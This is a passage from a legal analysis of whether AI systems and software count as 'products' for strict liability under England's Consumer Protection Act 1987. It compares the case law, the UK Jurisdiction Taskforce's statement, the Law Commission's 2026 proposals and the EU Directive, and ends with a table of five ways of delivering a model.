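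The common law term of fitness from *St Albans* leads to much the same division, because it requires both parties to have intended the program to achieve specified functions. A council that commissioned an AI system to count its taxpayers could probably rely on the term, but one that subscribed to a general-purpose chatbot and used it for the count probably could not. Even the first council might have to argue about how often a system can be wrong and still be "reasonably capable of achieving" its purpose, so it would do better to agree an acceptable error rate in writing.

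A supplier may also try to exclude the fitness term. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can still strike out an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, as happened with ICL's cap. But Southwark's experience suggests that a large customer with its own lawyers cannot rely on this protection.

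## Whether a defective AI system is a product under strict liability law

All the rights described so far depend on a contract. Suppose a household robot running a faulty AI model hits a visitor and breaks her wrist. She bought nothing, so she cannot rely on the statutory terms or Sir Iain Glidewell's common law term. She could sue for negligence, but she would have to prove that someone had been careless. Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* (the 1987 Act) makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for injuries the defect causes, so a victim can claim without proving carelessness or having bought the product.

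### How a remark about discs came to matter for injuries

Section 1 of the 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a product contained in another, such as a component. It does not mention software. Whether software is a product therefore depends on whether it is goods, and the best-known English discussion of that question is in *St Albans*.

In *Computer Associates*, the Court of Appeal relied on *St Albans* in a dispute over a sales agent's compensation, which involved no injured person. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) nevertheless concluded that the decision had made courts even less likely to treat software as a product under the 1987 Act. The article called it regrettable that the Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to English law, had left the question out of its project on automated vehicles, although 61% of respondents to a preliminary consultation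 wanted it included.

Applying Glidewell's interpretation of "goods" to the 1987 Act is open to challenge. He was interpreting a definition based on "personal chattels", a phrase that the 1987 Act does not use. Section 45 of that Act defines goods to include substances, growing crops, things attached to land, ships, aircraft and vehicles. The two Acts also have different purposes, since sale law protects a buyer's bargain and the 1987 Act compensates people harmed by unsafe products. A court could therefore give "goods" a wider meaning in the 1987 Act without contradicting Glidewell, although everything in the section 45 list is a physical thing.

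The word "electricity" in the 1987 Act's definition of a product shows that a product need not be tangible, but it also suggests that Parliament named the one intangible thing it wanted to include. The Act implemented a 1985 European directive with a similar definition, and in 1988 the European Commission told the European Parliament that the directive applied to software. That answer did not bind any court, but it shows that the wider reading dates from soon after the Act was passed.

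### What the Act compensates

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect", taking into account matters such as its marketing and any warnings. The claimant can sue the manufacturer, a company that put its own brand on the product, or the company that imported it into the UK. A shop or other supplier is liable only if it fails to identify one of them when the claimant asks.

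The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property. The property must be of a kind people ordinarily use privately, the claimant must have intended it mainly for private use, and the damage must exceed £275. The Act does not cover damage to the defective product itself or pure economic loss.

The program injured nobody and damaged no property, so St Albans would have lost a claim under the 1987 Act even if a court had accepted that software was a product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives a modern equivalent, a hypothetical retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. The retailer would have to rely on its contract or, with more difficulty, on negligence.

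### The Taskforce's reading of the present law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. It concluded that the 1987 Act covers AI in a physical product, such as a robot, but is unlikely to cover an AI system that is purely software, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expected most chatbots and generative AI tools to fall outside the Act.

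A claimant might argue that an AI system is a product because the definition includes "electricity", and the system runs on electrical signals and delivers its answers through them. Clyde & Co reports that the Taskforce also considered this argument and rejected it, surely rightly. Advice given by telephone also travels as an electrical signal, but that does not make bad advice a defect in the electricity.

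The Taskforce presented its conclusion as a prediction. The Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), reports the Taskforce's view that strict liability "typically" applies only to AI embedded in a tangible product, and adds that this could change. The Taskforce's statement does not bind courts, although judges have often cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

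Even AI inside a physical product may cause difficulty. In its draft, the Taskforce gave the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but not whether the fault lay in its AI system or in a capacitor, so the Taskforce did not expect AI to complicate such cases. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers disagreed, predicting in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that the manufacturer would blame the AI chip and leave the owner to pursue a chip maker abroad. That prediction seems overstated, because the maker of a finished product is liable under the Act for defects in its components.

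The association's point about updates is more serious. If the fridge overheats after a software update, the manufacturer may have a defence that the defect did not exist when it supplied the fridge. The owner may also be unable to find the fault, because they have the burnt fridge but probably not the software.

### The argument that the tangible line is out of date

Harry Lambert, a barrister who acts for claimants in technology cases, took the opposite view of standalone AI in Outer Temple Chambers' *The ChatBot will see you now* in January 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, which can use medical records and data from wearable devices to give guidance on matters such as test results. Lambert called *St Albans* the source of the "received wisdom" that software must have a physical form to be goods, and said that adhering strictly to that view was increasingly anachronistic.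 He relied on *Computer Associates*, in which he said the Supreme Court had rejected the Court of Appeal's analysis after a reference to the EU court.

The parties settled before the Supreme Court could give judgment, so Lambert can rely on a persuasive EU ruling on different legislation, but not on a Supreme Court decision.

His argument still has some force without one. The EU court's comparison of a download with a disc applies at least as well to injuries as to commission. A patient who follows a dangerous dosage from a program suffers the same harm whether the program was downloaded or came on a disc. But an English judge who accepted this reasoning would be extending strict liability to a whole industry while the Law Commission is consulting on whether Parliament should do so. In *Computer Associates*, Gloster LJ left a much smaller change to legislators. The Taskforce's prediction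 therefore looks more likely, at least until a court hears a case with a sympathetic claimant and no other remedy.

Lambert himself doubted that strict liability would help patients much. He cited an argument by Kellar and Wishart that the public cannot expect a diagnostic product never to be wrong, so a court would ask whether its error rate was abnormal. A program that raises more false alarms about skin cancer than a GP, but finds more early cancers, might not be defective. A developer could also point to warnings that its system was only an aid to human judgment.

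He thought negligence might serve claimants better, and relied on *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), in which a pathologist had misread a biopsy. The judge treated a pure diagnosis as either right or wrong, with no weighing of risks and benefits. This reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot because the pathologist had looked at the sample, whereas nobody at a developer looks at the user's test result. The claimant would instead have to show that the company was careless in designing, testing or marketing the system. The Taskforce thought courts could identify such carelessness for narrowly targeted applications. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it thought the developer of a general-purpose model would usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

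### Wrong instructions and wrong answers

If a court accepted that a chatbot was a product, it would still have to decide whether a wrong answer made the chatbot defective. Glidewell's example of a repair manual with one wrong instruction suggests that a wrong answer would. The EU Court of Justice reached a different result for a newspaper in *Krone*, decided in June 2021 under the 1985 directive.

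An Austrian newspaper printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but the column gave the application time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service separate from the printed paper, and the directive did not cover services. Treating the advice as part of the product would have erased the directive's distinction between products and services.

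This is close to Dehn's argument for ICL that a fault in the contents is not a fault in the disc. Glidewell rejected that argument for a buyer's claim against a seller, but the two results are compatible. Someone who buys a repair manual has paid for correct instructions and can fairly complain to the seller if they are wrong. That does not mean the publisher should compensate everyone who acts on them, even if it was careful. If a wrong instruction in the manual wrecked an engine, the buyer could have a good claim under the Sale of Goods Act but, on the reasoning in *Krone*, none under the 1987 Act. English courts may consider *Krone* but need not follow it, because the ruling came after the Brexit transition period.

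A fault in a program that moves a robot's arm is much like a fault in a gear. Unlike a newspaper column, the program takes effect without a human reading it and deciding whether to follow it. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify. Like the column, it consists of words and does harm only when someone acts on them. But the newspaper merely reproduced a columnist's mistake, while a chatbot generates its own answer, and a fault in the model may produce similar mistakes for many users.

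A blood glucose meter may be a better comparison. It also harms people only by giving them wrong information, such as a reading that leads a diabetic to inject too much insulin, yet few people would deny that an inaccurate meter is a defective product. A service that interprets a user's own test results is fairly similar to the meter, while a general chatbot that repeats a bad horseradish remedy from its training data is more like the newspaper.

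A federal court in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

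Other American courts have not settled the question either. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc notes that courts in two states disagreed on whether the same gambling app was a product. She also argues that the usual test of a defect is hard to apply to AI, because courts are used to judging a product's fixed condition and an AI product exhibits something more like behaviour.

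### The proposed reforms

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the definition of "product" should accommodate intangible technology. On 8 October 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that it should. The Commission's *Product liability* proposes a definition that includes software and AI systems, whether they are delivered on a physical medium or digitally. It also proposes a new definition of "supply" that covers products "irrespective of how they are delivered". Together, these changes would remove the distinction between a disc and a program for standalone AI.

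The definition would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, roughly the part of the Character.AI app that the Florida court treated as a product. Other proposals would allow compensation for lost or corrupted data and create a new framework for psychiatric harm. None of the Commission's key proposals would extend the regime to pure economic loss, so a council in St Albans' position would still need a contract that covered such losses.

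The Commission also proposes that, when a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove, a court could presume the product defective unless the producer shows otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would help the owner of the burnt fridge, who cannot inspect its software. It might matter more in practice than the new definition, because a claimant who can call an AI system a product still loses if they cannot prove what was wrong with it.

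Producers would keep their existing defences, with some updates for digital products. One defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow the producer to discover the defect. AI developers may want to use this defence because they often cannot predict how a model will fail. But in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court refused it to suppliers of infected blood who knew that some blood carried hepatitis C but could not tell which bags. Developers likewise know that their models sometimes give false answers, even if they cannot say which answers will be false.

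The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the 1987 Act is likely to govern injuries from AI for some time.

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software, including AI systems, a product, and its recitals specify that this applies whether the software is on a device or used over a network. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is at least likely. The directive does not apply in England, but CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is due to implement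 it by the same date. Someone injured by a downloaded program could therefore have a claim in Northern Ireland that they would not have in England.

### One faulty model, delivered in five ways

The example of the visitor with the broken wrist shows how much the present law depends on how software is delivered. Suppose the model steering the robot misjudges distances. In the first row of the table, the manufacturer sold the robot with the model built in. In the other rows, the owner already had a non-defective robot and paid the model's developer separately for the model. The answers cover only whether the visitor could rely on the supply of a product. She would still have to prove a defect or benefit from a presumption.

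| How the robot gets the model | 1987 Act | Law Commission proposal | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer builds it in | Yes, against the robot's maker; uncertain against the model's developer | Yes | Yes |
| The developer sells it on a drive | Probably, but uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| The owner downloads it | Probably not, but uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's engineer installs it and takes the disc away | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
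| The robot uses it over the internet | Very probably not | Probably; details uncertain | Yes |

The first row is uncertain because a component's producer is liable only if the component is itself a product. If a program is not goods, the visitor can sue the company that made the robot but perhaps not the company that made the faulty part. In the other rows, the robot's maker can answer that the robot was sound when it left the factory, so her claim depends on the model.

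She could apply to the drive Glidewell's view that a disc with a defective program on it is defective goods. *New tech, old law* (Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product that would bring an AI system within the 1987 Act. The developer could reply, using *Krone*, that the drive worked perfectly and only its contents were at fault. That reply should fail for a program that controls a machine, but no binding English authority rules it out.

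Installation by an engineer matches the facts of St Albans, where ICL's employee loaded the program and no disc changed hands. A download makes the visitor's claim slightly more promising, because the EU court's ruling on sales agents dealt with that form of delivery. Use over the internet is the weakest case under the 1987 Act, because the owner receives no copy and the High Court has treated a comparable arrangement as a service. The Law Commission's proposed wording on AI "supplied digitally" seems wide enough to cover such use, but much will depend on how any legislation separates a digital product from a service.

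Under the EU Directive, all five answers are the same if the model first reached the market after 9 December 2026 and its developer supplied it commercially. The answers would be less certain if the model had injured someone by giving bad advice instead of moving an arm. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so a European court would have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is more like the newspaper's horseradish remedy or a false meter reading.
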